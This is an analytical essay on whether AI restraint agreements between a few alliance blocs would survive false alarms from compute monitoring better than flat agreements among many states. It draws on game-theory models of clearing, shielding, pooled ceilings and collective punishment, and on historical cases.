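# Alliance Blocs and AI Restraint: Agreements Between a Few Blocs Instead of Many States

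## What a bloc-to-bloc AI agreement is, and why noise matters

In an AI restraint agreement, states limit some part of AI development, such as the size of training runs, on condition that others do the same. No such agreement exists. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two powers to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

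Researchers have meanwhile drafted possible agreements, usually centred on those two countries. Other countries could be included in two ways. Dozens of states could sign separately, each answerable for itself, or a few alliances could sign, each with a leading state that makes sure its allies comply and deals with the other side on their behalf. The choice may affect how well the agreement withstands mistakes, because a country can appear to be breaking the agreement when it is complying.

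### What the parties would limit

Much of the attention has gone to training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, measures it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and would monitor training runs of 10²² FLOP or more, roughly a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Compute is a proxy for the real target, the finished model's abilities, which nobody can confidently predict before training. A cap on compute would also leave a good deal of progress untouched, because models would keep improving through better data and algorithms, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

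Other designs limit the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a cap on the total computing power an actor may own. Such a cap is simpler to check than a limit on training because inspectors need to know only that nobody has a hidden cluster, not what the declared chips are calculating.

A third kind of limit applies to research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, as a test case. Under this plan, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035, when models match top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train only in audited clusters, and both countries make their research visible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement policies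 in eight proposals for international AI agreements, and many of the policies appear in several proposals.

### Why compliance depends on expectations

No court could force a great power to comply with terms like these. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Some researchers have suggested hardware that would let each signatory switch off the others' AI development by withholding a digital key. Finke assumes that no such hardware is in place and concludes that a state's main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to its reputation.

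Reputation seems to provide only weak support for an agreement about a technology that both governments regard as a strategic prize. Reciprocity provides stronger support, because each side holds back expecting the other to do the same, and will stop holding back if the other stops. Baker and colleagues note that without some way to check compliance, states may refuse to hold back, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

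Gan models this as a game between two countries, with payoffs chosen for illustration. If both keep the pause, each gets 2.5 before the cost of monitoring. If both race, each gets 1.0. A country that secretly advances undetected gets 3.2, while one that catches its rival advancing but keeps waiting gets 0.6. Suppose a secret advance has a chance *p* of being detected in time for the other side to respond. The cheating country can then expect 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), which equals the 2.5 from compliance when *p* is about 0.32. Detection therefore doesn't have to be close to certain to deter cheating, as long as the threat to respond is believable. The threat is believable in this example because a country that catches the other cheating does better by restarting (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

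The game has another equilibrium, in which both countries race. A country that expects its rival to race does best by racing too, even if the two have signed an agreement. So the agreement lasts only while each government believes that the other is complying, which they judge from meters, inspectors' reports and intelligence.

### Noise and false alarms

Noise means errors in what states observe of each other. These errors can hide cheating, or they can make a complying state look like it is cheating, which is called a false alarm.

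An agreement might forbid large training runs and put a power meter on the supply line of every big data centre. When many chips train a model together, their power use rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up and slows down. But the detector picks up only the rhythm, and permitted work may produce a similar one. For example, a company that runs a finished model through a huge batch of test questions also sends its chips through the same steps over and over. Its meter readings could then look like a forbidden training run even though it has kept to the agreement.

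In simulation, the detector raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 facility-days of permitted work. But the researchers simulated that work with their own model of how a data centre serves users, which they have not checked against measured power traces, so the false alarm rate at real facilities could be much higher. On a single real chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that power management caused a slow cycle at a frequency within the range the detector searches.

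Some measurements on working hardware exist. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to one Nvidia chip, recorded the chip doing permitted work, and had a monitor flag anything that departed from the recording. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. When the reference recording covered only one kind of permitted work and left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An inspector who forgot to record idle time could cause the same false alarms in the field, without bad faith on either side.

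Human sources also generate noise, since whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies may turn up evidence that is merely suggestive. Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier might take after an ambiguous finding, from mildest to most severe. It can ask for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts, and then investigate the site or organisation. If doubt remains, it can seek more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows or, in an extreme case, demand that the other side shut down some of its clusters during the inquiry. The enforcing states can also impose a partial penalty, so that nobody gets away with a series of small, deniable violations.

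Gan's numbers roughly show the damage when these steps fail. Gan derives that a government will respond to a true finding of cheating by restarting development. A government that cannot tell a false finding from a true one will respond to both the same way. The accused country knows it has complied, but it now faces a rival that is racing, so it does better by racing too. Both countries fall from 2.5 to 1.0 even though neither has cheated.

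Inquiries also take time, and the time available to respond shrinks as a pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader if it began cheating at the outset, but only 5.7 months if it began two years in. Both countries find the agreement worth keeping through month 18.9, but only through month 14.8 if the injured side needs a month to restart. An inquiry that delayed the response by a month would have the same effect.

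### Flat agreements, blocs and leaders

Each added party is another source of alarms, because it brings its own data centres and meters, companies with odd but legal workloads, and officials who file declarations late or wrongly. Its government must also interpret everyone else's alarms. Gan, citing the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, notes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if export controls keep AI chips concentrated in a few places, fewer governments have to take part for monitoring to work.

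In a flat agreement, every state is a separate party and answers only for itself. Finke, for example, imagines an agreement signed by China and the 32 NATO members, which would have 33 parties. A bloc is a group of states that acts as one party and answers to the other side for its members. The bloc leader is the state that monitors and disciplines the other members. If NATO signed Finke's agreement as a bloc led by the United States, there would be two parties.

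A bloc agreement would keep the same data centres and meters but change who handles an alarm. Suppose a Dutch facility shows the suspicious rhythm. Under a flat agreement, China raises the matter with the Dutch government, and any other signatory may react as well. Under a bloc agreement, China raises it with the United States, which may already have noticed the signal and sent someone to look. If the United States explains or corrects the problem before China responds, it has cleared the alarm. How much safety this adds depends on how often the bloc leader clears alarms and how much of the agreement collapses when the leader fails, since a breakdown between two blocs would release every member from the agreement at once.

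### The four jobs of a leader

"Leadership" is too loose a word to test against history. A bloc leader may take over four separate jobs:

1. **Setting the rule.** The leader decides, alone or in negotiation with its allies, what each ally may do: how large a training run, how many chips, which exports.
2. **Watching.** It finds out whether the allies comply, through inspections, reporting duties or its own intelligence services.
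3. **Correcting.** When an ally breaks the rule, the leader gets it to stop, perhaps by persuasion, perhaps by withholding technology or protection that the ally needs.
4. **Answering to the rival.** The leader takes the rival's complaints about its allies, tells the rival what it found, and accepts that the rival may hold the whole bloc responsible.

States often do some of these jobs without the rest. A leader can write its allies' rules with little idea whether they follow them, or watch them closely without any means of changing what they do. Answering to the rival turns a group of friendly states into a single party, but it achieves little alone. If Washington assures Beijing that a Dutch laboratory has ended a forbidden run, Beijing can rely on that assurance only to the extent that Washington can see inside the laboratory and shut the run down.

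Beijing would also worry about shielding, in which a leader that discovers a real breach by an ally conceals or excuses it. The access that lets a leader clear false alarms also makes it easier for it to hide real breaches.

### Allies against a rival, and a bargain with one

When a powerful state tells its allies what they may do with AI technology, it can be doing either of two things that look alike. It may be aligning them against a rival, for instance by getting them to stop selling the rival advanced equipment, or holding them to a bargain it has made with the rival.

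In November 2026, the United States tightened controls on China and announced an agreement with it within days of each other. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. On 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Netherlands and Japan had aligned their controls on chip-making equipment with American rules in 2023. That alignment belongs with the chip controls, because neither government owed China anything under it.

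The difference affects the leader's motives. When an ally sells China a forbidden machine, China gains and the United States loses, so Washington has reason to find out and Beijing has reason to keep quiet. If an ally instead secretly exceeds a limit agreed with China, China loses and the United States may benefit. Washington would then have to punish a breach that helps its own side, and Beijing could not be sure that it would. The problem is milder when a leader has its own reasons to want an ally restrained, as the superpowers often did when their allies considered building nuclear weapons. Even so, a government's record of disciplining allies over exports to a rival does not show that it would discipline them for the rival's benefit.

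Nobody has tried an AI restraint agreement between a few blocs or a flat one among many states, so evidence about which would survive noise better has to come from other arrangements in which a leader or a group did at least one of the four jobs for its members. The main case is the chip-equipment alignment of 2023, because it involves AI hardware and allies that an American-led bloc would need. The other cases, from medieval merchant communities to Cold War arms control, provide evidence that it lacks, above all about answering to the other side.

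## What merging states into blocs does to false alarms

Suppose twenty states join an AI restraint agreement and all comply. In each period, every state has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, and any alarm ends the agreement. These numbers are illustrative, as are the ones below for leaders, limits and penalties. The chance of a period passing without an alarm is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. So the agreement has an 18% chance of collapsing in each period even though nobody cheats, and only a 13% chance of lasting ten periods.

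If the same twenty states form two blocs of ten, each liable for all its members, a bloc avoids a false alarm with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The probability that both blocs avoid one is 0.904², which is about 82% again. Reducing the number of signatories from twenty to two doesn't by itself make a false alarm less likely, because the same twenty states still produce the alarms.

Fewer players can also help cooperation by reducing doubt about what the others will do. In a laboratory experiment, *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) compared pairs with groups of four, keeping the cost of cooperating the same. The initial cooperation rate was 50.3% in pairs and 3.5% in groups of four. The experiment did not test the effect of mistaken accusations, however. Two blocs would have the pairs' advantage only if each acted as one player. If a leader had to persuade nine allies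 before every decision, the large group's problem would recur inside the bloc.

### What counts as an alarm

The 1% in the example needs interpretation because real detectors raise alarms at very different rates depending on how long they watch. Kimpson and colleagues set their power-meter detector to flag 1% of five-minute windows of permitted work. If each of the 288 windows in a day were independent and every flag counted as an accusation, a compliant data centre would face about a 94% chance of at least one accusation a day. The researchers got a much lower rate, 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, by adding up the evidence from successive windows and raising an alarm only when the total passed a threshold.

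In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 to tell training apart from other work with 97% accuracy. About three readings in every 100 were wrong, so an inspector who acted on each reading separately would soon be overwhelmed by mistakes.

*Test-then-Punish* (2026) applies a version of this rule to games in which players cannot see each other's strategies. A player punishes another only after a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the other is complying. The test can still flag a compliant player or miss a violation. Baker and colleagues likewise expect a verifier to establish only a probability that a state is compliant, such as 90%. The 1% in the example is therefore best understood as the chance that suspicion of a compliant state remains after routine technical checks and reaches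 a government that must decide what to do.

### Clearing

A bloc can reduce the risk if its leader clears alarms. If the United States and China each lead nine allies and clear 80% of the alarms about them, an ally's chance of causing a breakdown falls from 1% to 0.2%. The leaders' own alarms stay at 1% each, because neither has a leader to vouch for it. The risk per period is then 1 − 0.99² × 0.998¹⁸, or about 5.5%.

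| Who clears alarms | Risk of a mistaken breakdown per period | Chance of lasting ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.2% | 13% |
| Leaders clear half of their allies' alarms | 10.4% | 33% |
| Leaders clear 80% of their allies' alarms | 5.5% | 57% |
| Leaders clear all of their allies' alarms | 2.0% | 82% |
| A joint commission clears 80% of all alarms | 3.9% | 67% |

The last row matters because a flat agreement could also have somebody to clear alarms, such as the standing commission of experts that Baker and colleagues describe. If the commission and the leaders each cleared the same share of the alarms they handle, the commission would clear more in total, since it can also look into alarms about the United States and China. To match it, the leaders would have to clear a share about 11% larger, so if the commission clears half, they would have to clear 56%. If the commission clears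 more than 90%, the leaders cannot match it even by clearing every alarm about their allies.

So the case for blocs depends on their leaders clearing false alarms better than a neutral body would, which is plausible in some respects. A leader may hold intelligence about its allies that it would never give to a commission, and it can press an ally to open a site quickly. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the rhythms that each facility's hardware produces by itself, much as physicists searching for gravitational waves discard candidates that coincide with known instrumental signals. Drawing up the list requires access to the hardware, which a Dutch operator might grant more readily to American engineers than to a commission with Chinese members.

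The same closeness makes the leader's findings less convincing to the rival. If a commission found that a Dutch facility had not broken the agreement, the finding would carry some weight in Beijing because Chinese experts had taken part. An American finding would have to persuade Beijing without that help, and the alarm would not be cleared until Beijing was satisfied too.

### Shielding

Suppose that monitoring catches 90% of real breaches, and that an ally gains 1 from a breach, which it keeps even if caught, but loses 2 if the other bloc learns of it. The ally can expect a net 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 from a breach, so it complies. If its leader shields half of the breaches that monitoring catches, the other bloc learns of only 45%, and the ally can expect a net gain of 1 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.1. Breaching becomes worthwhile for the ally once the leader shields more than about 44% of the breaches caught.

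An agreement can tolerate more shielding if its deterrent was strong to begin with. In Gan's two-country game, a detection chance of about 32% was enough to deter cheating, so 45% would still deter it. A leader there would have to shield around 65% of breaches before cheating became worthwhile. An agreement can tolerate a partly dishonest leader if the gain from cheating is small and the response is severe, but it has little room for one if it relied on near-certain detection.

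A second problem affects honest leaders too. The rival can't tell clearing from shielding, because in both cases an alarm sounds and the leader investigates and reports that nothing was wrong. Suppose that each ally cheats in one period out of 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, with leaders clearing 80% of false alarms and shielding half of detected breaches. Then about 5% of the alarms that leaders dismiss come from real breaches. If allies cheat in one period out of 100, the share is 36%.

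At 5%, Beijing might reasonably accept Washington's word in most cases and check a few for itself, but at 36% that would be foolish. It would then disregard many honest explanations, and the clearing rate in the earlier calculation would fall. So clearing and shielding aren't independent, because a leader that shields often will also find it harder to clear false alarms.

### Pooled ceilings

Blocs could also reduce false alarms by changing what is measured. In a flat agreement, each state has its own limit, for example on the chips it owns. A bloc could instead accept a single limit on its total, called a pooled ceiling, and divide the shares among its members. The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990 set bloc-wide limits on tanks and other heavy weapons.

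Every measurement has some error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and ten compliant states each stay 1.5 standard errors below their limits. Each state's measured value will still exceed its limit 6.7% of the time, so at least one of the ten will trigger a false alarm about 50% of the time.

If an inspector adds the ten measurements together, some will be too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. The error in the total is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the error for one state, instead of ten times. If the ceiling is 1.5 of these pooled standard errors above the bloc's true total, a false alarm occurs 6.7% of the time.

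This comparison overstates the pooled ceiling's advantage, because separate limits can produce equally few false alarms if each state keeps a wider margin. If each state stays 2.46 standard errors below its limit, the ten separate limits also produce a false alarm 6.7% of the time. The table compares the three arrangements, using one state's standard error as the unit.

| | Ten limits, margin of 1.5 each | Ten limits, margin of 2.46 each | One pooled ceiling, margin of 4.7 in total |
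|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 50% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Chance of catching one state that goes up by 5 | over 99% | 99% | 53% |
| Chance of an alarm if all ten go up by 1 | 97.5% | 52% | 95% |
| Room that the ten leave unused | 15 | 24.6 | 4.7 |

When one member adds 5 standard errors to its holdings, a check against its own limit detects the increase almost every time. A check of the pooled total against the bloc's ceiling detects it about half the time, because the total includes the combined errors of ten states. Pooling is better at detecting a small excess by every member, because the excesses add up faster than the errors do. It also lets the bloc work much closer to its limit, which may be why it appeals to governments that want as much computing power as the agreement allows.

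For AI, a large breach by one member is probably the more dangerous kind, since a single well-equipped laboratory can train a frontier model. Even when a breach pushes the bloc's total over the pooled ceiling, the total doesn't show which member is responsible. The rival has to rely on the leader to find the culprit, so the leader needs to measure each ally separately anyway.

Negotiators could also set the ceiling too high. The obvious method, adding up the ten old limits, would put it 15 standard errors above the true total. False alarms would then occur about once in a million periods, but the ceiling would catch the single large breach less than 0.1% of the time.

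### Frequent small losses or rare total ones

The analysis so far assumes that any unresolved alarm ends the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same assumption in its model of an AI agreement and acknowledges that it is a simplification. In practice, suspicious behaviour ranges from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre, and states could respond to a refused inspection without ending the agreement.

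A flat agreement could suspend only the accused state. If each of twenty members had a 1% chance of a false alarm per period, the agreement would lose an average of 0.2 members a period. Even if no suspended state returned, an average of about 18 members would remain after ten periods. The two blocs whose leaders clear 80% of alarms have a 57% chance of still having all their members after ten periods and a 43% chance of having none.

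That average treats the United States and China as ordinary members. Suspending either would probably end the agreement, but this risk is about 2% a period in both designs, so the comparison depends on the allies. An unresolved alarm about an ally removes one of the twenty members from the flat agreement but ends the bloc agreement for all twenty. To match the flat agreement, the bloc leaders have to clear 19 out of every 20 alarms about their allies, or 95%. Clearing 80% looked good compared with an agreement that any alarm could end, but it is well short of 95%.

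Still, the 95% assumes that a suspension removes only the suspended member, which favours the flat design. Suspending a state also frees it from the limit. The others can probably accept that if the state has few chips. But if it has a leading AI company, its neighbours may decide that they can't stay bound while it races ahead, and one departure could lead to more. If each suspension led four other members to leave on average, the agreement would lose a quarter of its members each time, and the leaders would only have to clear 75%.

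Suspension from a flat agreement also won't deter violations if it only frees the state from the agreement's limits. The members need a further penalty that they can apply to one state alone, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

### Why collective punishment works badly in large groups

Formal research has examined whether to punish only the offender or everybody. Without noise, collective punishment can hold together a group of any size, because each member knows that its own defection would certainly cause a collapse and that nothing else would. With noise, somebody in a large group will usually appear to have defected, so a member thinking of cheating can assume that its own behaviour will seldom decide whether the punishment comes.

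Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove how severe the problem is. In their model, N players interact repeatedly and multiply the next period's payoff by a discount factor δ, which is closer to 1 the more patient they are. Each player's action produces a partly random individual outcome, independently of the other players, and every possible outcome has a probability of at least π whatever the player does. No player's payoff in a period can vary by more than ū.

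They model collective punishment as a *co-linear equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, players respond to the public record so that everyone's future payoffs move together, with any change in player *i*'s being a fixed multiple of the change in the first player's. An outcome is *ε-myopic* if the single-period gain from deviating, averaged over all players, is at most ε. Roughly, players are then doing what suits them today, and the threat of future punishment hardly affects them.

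The theorem holds for any positive values of π, ū, ε and a further number ρ. If (1 − δ) × exp(N^(1−ρ)) grows without limit along a sequence of games within the bounds on noise and payoffs, then from some point in the sequence onwards every co-linear equilibrium is ε-myopic. This means that as a group grows, collective punishment stops working unless the players' patience grows exponentially with the size of the group.

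The proof looks for the best collective punishment available, which turns out to be a threshold. Everyone suffers if the number of good outcomes falls below it. The designer wants a single defection to have a high chance of tipping the group over the threshold, and wants honest mistakes to have a low chance of doing so. Let z* be the threshold's distance from the expected number of good outcomes, measured in standard deviations, and ν the gain from deviating once. In the simplest symmetric case, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the threshold must satisfy

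φ(z*) / Φ(z*) ≥ ν √(π(1 − π)N) / ū,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at z* and Φ the area below z*. The right-hand side grows with the square root of N. To keep up, the designer has to push the threshold further and further into the tail, until the punishment almost never happens and has to be gigantic when it does. But no punishment can exceed what the players stand to lose over the whole future, which is ū/(1 − δ), so only extreme patience can rescue the scheme.

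Punishing individuals requires far less patience than punishing the whole group. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if the public record contains a separate signal about each player, and deviations show up in it clearly enough, patience only has to grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of N. If inspectors can check only a fixed number of randomly chosen players each period, more patience is needed. Growth somewhat faster than N log N is then enough, which is still far slower than the exponential growth that collective punishment requires. So even when information is scarce, penalising the offenders that inspectors happen to find works better in a large group than judging everyone by one total, as a pooled ceiling does.

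A real example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers with over 90% of Canada's output. It monitors its members' sales. A producer who breaks the rules may have the sugar shack searched and the syrup impounded, and could ultimately lose the farm. The other producers carry on as before, so fear of a general price war does not seem to be why members comply.

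The theorem describes what happens as groups grow, so it doesn't establish anything about twenty states in particular. It does apply to a structure that blocs might have, though. If the only sanction is the collapse of the agreement, all twenty states gain or lose together, whether they signed singly or as two blocs. The definition even covers two groups where whatever hurts one helps the other. An ally tempted to cheat would still be one member among many, and its behaviour would seldom decide the outcome.

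A leader can change this by disciplining the offending ally. If Washington cuts off chips to the one ally that exceeded its share and leaves the other eight alone, it is using the kind of sanction that works in large groups. In-group policing, where each group punishes its own offenders and the other group holds back, has the same advantage. A bloc is therefore promising because its leader can police its members, and making the whole bloc liable is useful mainly as a way to get the leader to do so. A bloc is a hierarchy with limited monitoring, and Sugaya and Wolitzky leave the design of such hierarchies to future research.

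### Alarms that arrive together

All these calculations assume that one state's false alarms are independent of another's, but they may well be correlated, because the states would probably use many of the same chips, meters and inspection manuals. The power-management cycle that Kimpson and colleagues found on one Nvidia card appeared whenever its load varied, and it could appear on cards of the same type in other countries. The researchers also warn that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated than in their simulation, for instance because of background work that persists for weeks. If inspectors everywhere followed the same manual and skipped recording idle time, Kimpson's near-permanent alarm could occur in twenty countries at once.

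Suppose half of each state's 1% chance of a false alarm per period comes from a shared fault that sets off every alarm together. The chance of at least one false alarm then falls from 18% to 10%. An agreement that any single alarm can end is therefore more likely to last, because twenty alarms at once do no more damage than one.

Merging states into blocs hurts a flat agreement that suspends only the accused. The average loss is still 1% of members per period, but half of it now comes from rare episodes in which all twenty states are accused at once, which removes part of the advantage of losing members gradually.

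How merging affects the chance of clearing false alarms depends on whether each alarm needs its own inquiry. If nine simultaneous alarms need nine separate inquiries, each with an 80% chance of success, the leader clears all nine only 13% of the time. But a single discovery, that the new meters misread this model of chip, might clear them all. That discovery seems more likely if both blocs use the faulty meters, because Beijing would know that its own facilities had complied and would have reason to suspect the meters before it suspected the Americans.

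Correlated errors hurt a pooled ceiling most, because only independent errors cancel out. If the ten states' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, a ceiling that assumes independence will raise a false alarm 14% of the time instead of 6.7%. If all ten meters share exactly the same error, it will do so 32% of the time. Ten separate limits with margins of 1.5 would then raise a false alarm only 6.7% of the time, making them better than the pooled ceiling instead of worse.

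Sugaya and Wolitzky also assume independence, and say it is an open question whether their results hold without it. But they show that their general limit on cooperation in large groups, which covers both targeted and collective punishment, weakens when players share noise. If everyone shares it, the limit no longer depends on group size.

### When blocs do better and when they do worse

Blocs help most when a dispute over a minor member could bring down the whole agreement and no neutral body has the access to settle it. Leaders then have to resolve most alarms about their allies, convince the rival that they have done so honestly, and punish an offending ally individually. Blocs also help more if most alarms are about allies, because a leader that clears its allies does nothing to resolve alarms about itself. The United States and China would probably cause more than their share of alarms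 because they have more data centres.

Blocs do worse than a flat agreement if the flat agreement can suspend one state without other states leaving too, because bloc leaders then have to clear about 95% of false alarms to compete. Blocs also do worse if a joint commission would clear alarms nearly as well as the leaders, or if a leader gains from its allies' breaches and shields enough of them to make cheating worthwhile. A pooled ceiling suits a bloc whose members might all slightly exceed their shares and whose meters err independently, but it is a poor choice if the main worry is that one ally has a secret project.

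## A model and a medieval case of groups policing their own members

In the 1990s, political scientists modeled how in-group policing can keep the peace between ethnic groups, whose members must often deal with strangers from the other group. In their model, people meet at random, and peace can last for either of two reasons. People may behave because they expect any quarrel to grow into a spiral of conflict between both groups, or because their own group will punish them if they don't. Medieval merchant towns relied on both the threat of a spiral and in-group punishment.

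### Two ways to keep the peace

A small version of the game, with illustrative numbers, shows how each works. Two towns have 100 people each. Each person makes one deal per period, and one deal in five is with someone from the other town. If both partners are honest, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the honest partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. People know their neighbours' records, but can tell only which town an outsider comes from. Everyone values a payoff in the next period at 90% of the same payoff now.

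Suppose that after any offence between the towns, everybody cheats everybody from the other town from then on, while business within each town carries on as before. This is an equilibrium, because someone who expects to be cheated does better by cheating too (0) than by staying honest (−1). A person tempted to start trouble would gain an extra 1 today. He would then lose 1 in every later deal with an outsider, or 0.2 per period on average, which adds up to 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 at today's value. So he stays honest. In general, the threat works if

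*q* × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ *g*,

where *q* is the share of deals that cross between towns, δ the weight on the next period and *g* the extra gain from cheating. If only one deal in ten were with an outsider, the loss would be 0.9 and the threat would fail. Retaliation doesn't have to last forever, however. With one deal in five, eight periods of it are enough.

Under in-group policing, the victim's town does nothing. The offender's neighbours know who he is and fine him, and if he won't pay, they expel him and he loses all his future business. That business is worth 9 to him, so he will pay any fine up to 9, and any fine above 1 exceeds his gain. The fine *F* must therefore satisfy *g* < *F* ≤ δ / (1 − δ). The victim's neighbours can keep dealing honestly with the other town because they expect honest treatment in return.

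Mistakes affect the two arrangements very differently. Suppose that 1% of honest acts between the towns look like cheating. There are 40 such acts per period, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%, and a spiral would start after about three periods on average. The threat of a spiral also deters less, because peace will probably collapse soon whatever a would-be cheat does. His expected loss from starting a spiral falls from 1.8 to about 0.3, so cheating becomes worthwhile and the towns can't keep the peace this way. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem describes the same weakness of collective punishment in large groups.

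With policing, the same mistake leads to a fine for one innocent person. A fine of 2 costs the average person 0.004 per period, and business between the towns continues. But the shielding problem remains, because the victim's town has to trust neighbours it can't observe. If they let off more than about half of the offenders, a fine of 2 no longer deters.

Game theorists have since extended the framework from two equal groups to any number of groups of any size. The effect of the spiral threat depends heavily on group size. Suppose that one town has 20 people and the other 180, and that everyone's partner is drawn at random from the whole population. People in the small town deal with outsiders about 90% of the time, and people in the large one about 10%. A small-town cheat would lose about 8.1 from a permanent breakdown and a large-town cheat only 0.9, so the threat restrains the small town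 but not the large one. Policing avoids this problem because each town collects its own fines. Two AI blocs could be similarly mismatched if one had far more to lose than the other from the end of the agreement.

The extension also allows people to belong to several groups at once, as states do. The Netherlands, for example, is both an American ally and a member of the European Union. If a Dutch laboratory came under suspicion, the United States and the EU might both claim the right to deal with it, or each might leave it to the other.

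### How two players still misread each other

Even if each group policed its own members perfectly, the two leaders would still have to interpret each other's behaviour. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models how two groups that would both prefer peace can end up fighting because of a mistake, and why they eventually stop.

The groups take turns, and a new representative acts each time. He responds to the previous representative, who came from the other group, and then makes an opening move towards the next one. All he knows about the past is a signal of whether the last opening was friendly or hostile. A friendly move looks hostile with probability π, but a hostile move never looks friendly. Each group also has a small chance, μ₀, of being aggressive, which means it is always hostile. Other groups like peace best, but would rather meet hostility with hostility than with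 friendliness.

A representative who sees a friendly signal knows that the other group isn't aggressive, so he is friendly too. After a hostile signal he has to work out what caused it. The other group may be aggressive. Or somebody may have misread a friendly move at some point, with each side answering hostility with hostility ever since. For the representative at turn *t*, the chance that the other group is aggressive is

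μₜ = μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)).

The term (1 − π)ᵗ is the chance that nobody has yet made a mistake. It shrinks over time, so hostility becomes weaker evidence of aggression. At some turn *T*, the representative thinks a mistake is likely enough to risk a friendly move. If the other group is not aggressive and reads the move correctly, peace returns. The next representative is then in the same position as the first one to receive a signal, and the cycle can begin again.

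As an illustration, suppose peace is worth 1, mutual hostility 0, and a friendly move met with hostility −1. Suppose also that 1% of friendly moves look hostile and that each group initially sees a 5% chance that the other is aggressive. A representative will then open with a friendly move if he puts that chance below about 49.5%. If the first signal is hostile, the representative who receives it puts the chance at 84%. That estimate falls to 64% at the third turn and 52% at the fifth. At the sixth it is 47%, which is below the threshold, so the representative tries peace.

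More accurate observation hardly changes the share of openings that are hostile. If one friendly move in 10,000 looks hostile, rather than one in 100, each group is much slower to suspect a mistake, and the cycle lengthens from 6 turns to 541. Between two groups that are not aggressive, about 2.5% of openings are hostile at the higher error rate and 2.7% at the lower one. If each group initially sees a 30% chance that the other is aggressive, the figures are 24% and 23%. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) conclude more generally that in a dynamic model, conflict between states that want peace can remain fairly likely even as misperception becomes vanishingly rare.

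That is less discouraging for an AI agreement of limited length. A five-year pause might well end before a very rare mistake happened, so accurate meters would still be worth having. But how the cycle ends is not very reassuring. Groups that stop fighting can go back to trading, but countries that had raced for several turns would have more capable models and couldn't return to where they had paused.

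The cycle also depends on forgetting, because a group that knew the other side had misread its move would try to correct the mistake, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge. Parties to an AI agreement could keep a shared record of every alarm, who raised it and what the inquiry found, but this would help only if they told each other their suspicions. The 2023 chapter uses "misunderstanding" to mean uncertainty about what an adversary has seen or how much it trusts you, which arises when observations are private. If Beijing concluded from its own intelligence that a Dutch laboratory was cheating and didn't tell Washington, Washington couldn't dispel the suspicion.

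Members can cause the misreading too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky imagine an ally of Athens acting more aggressively than Athenian leaders wanted, and Sparta mistaking this for Athenian policy. In a real case, mobs took to the streets of Bogotá after the Colombian Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948. The Conservatives took the unrest for a Liberal move against them, and all-out civil war followed. In the 2014 model, the error rate π can also stand for the share of a group's members who are always hostile, including provocateurs. A leader that restrains such members makes misreadings rarer. By the arithmetic above, it would also make each remaining one harder to recognise as a mistake, unless the other side could see what the leader had done.

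### Towns that answered for their merchants

Late medieval merchants often paid or delivered goods in another town, long after striking a bargain, so one party had to trust a stranger to honor the deal. Europe had no central legal system that could enforce these contracts, and local elites controlled the local courts, which favored local interests. A lender who sued a foreign debtor in the debtor's home court had good reason to expect an unfair hearing.

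According to Greif, in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, towns across Europe dealt with this through what he calls the community responsibility system. If a merchant defaulted and his town's court didn't compensate the lender, the whole community was liable. The lender's town could, for example, seize the goods of other merchants from the defaulter's town. A lender therefore didn't need to know a foreign merchant's record, as long as he knew where the merchant came from and his town could reach the merchant's fellow townsmen.

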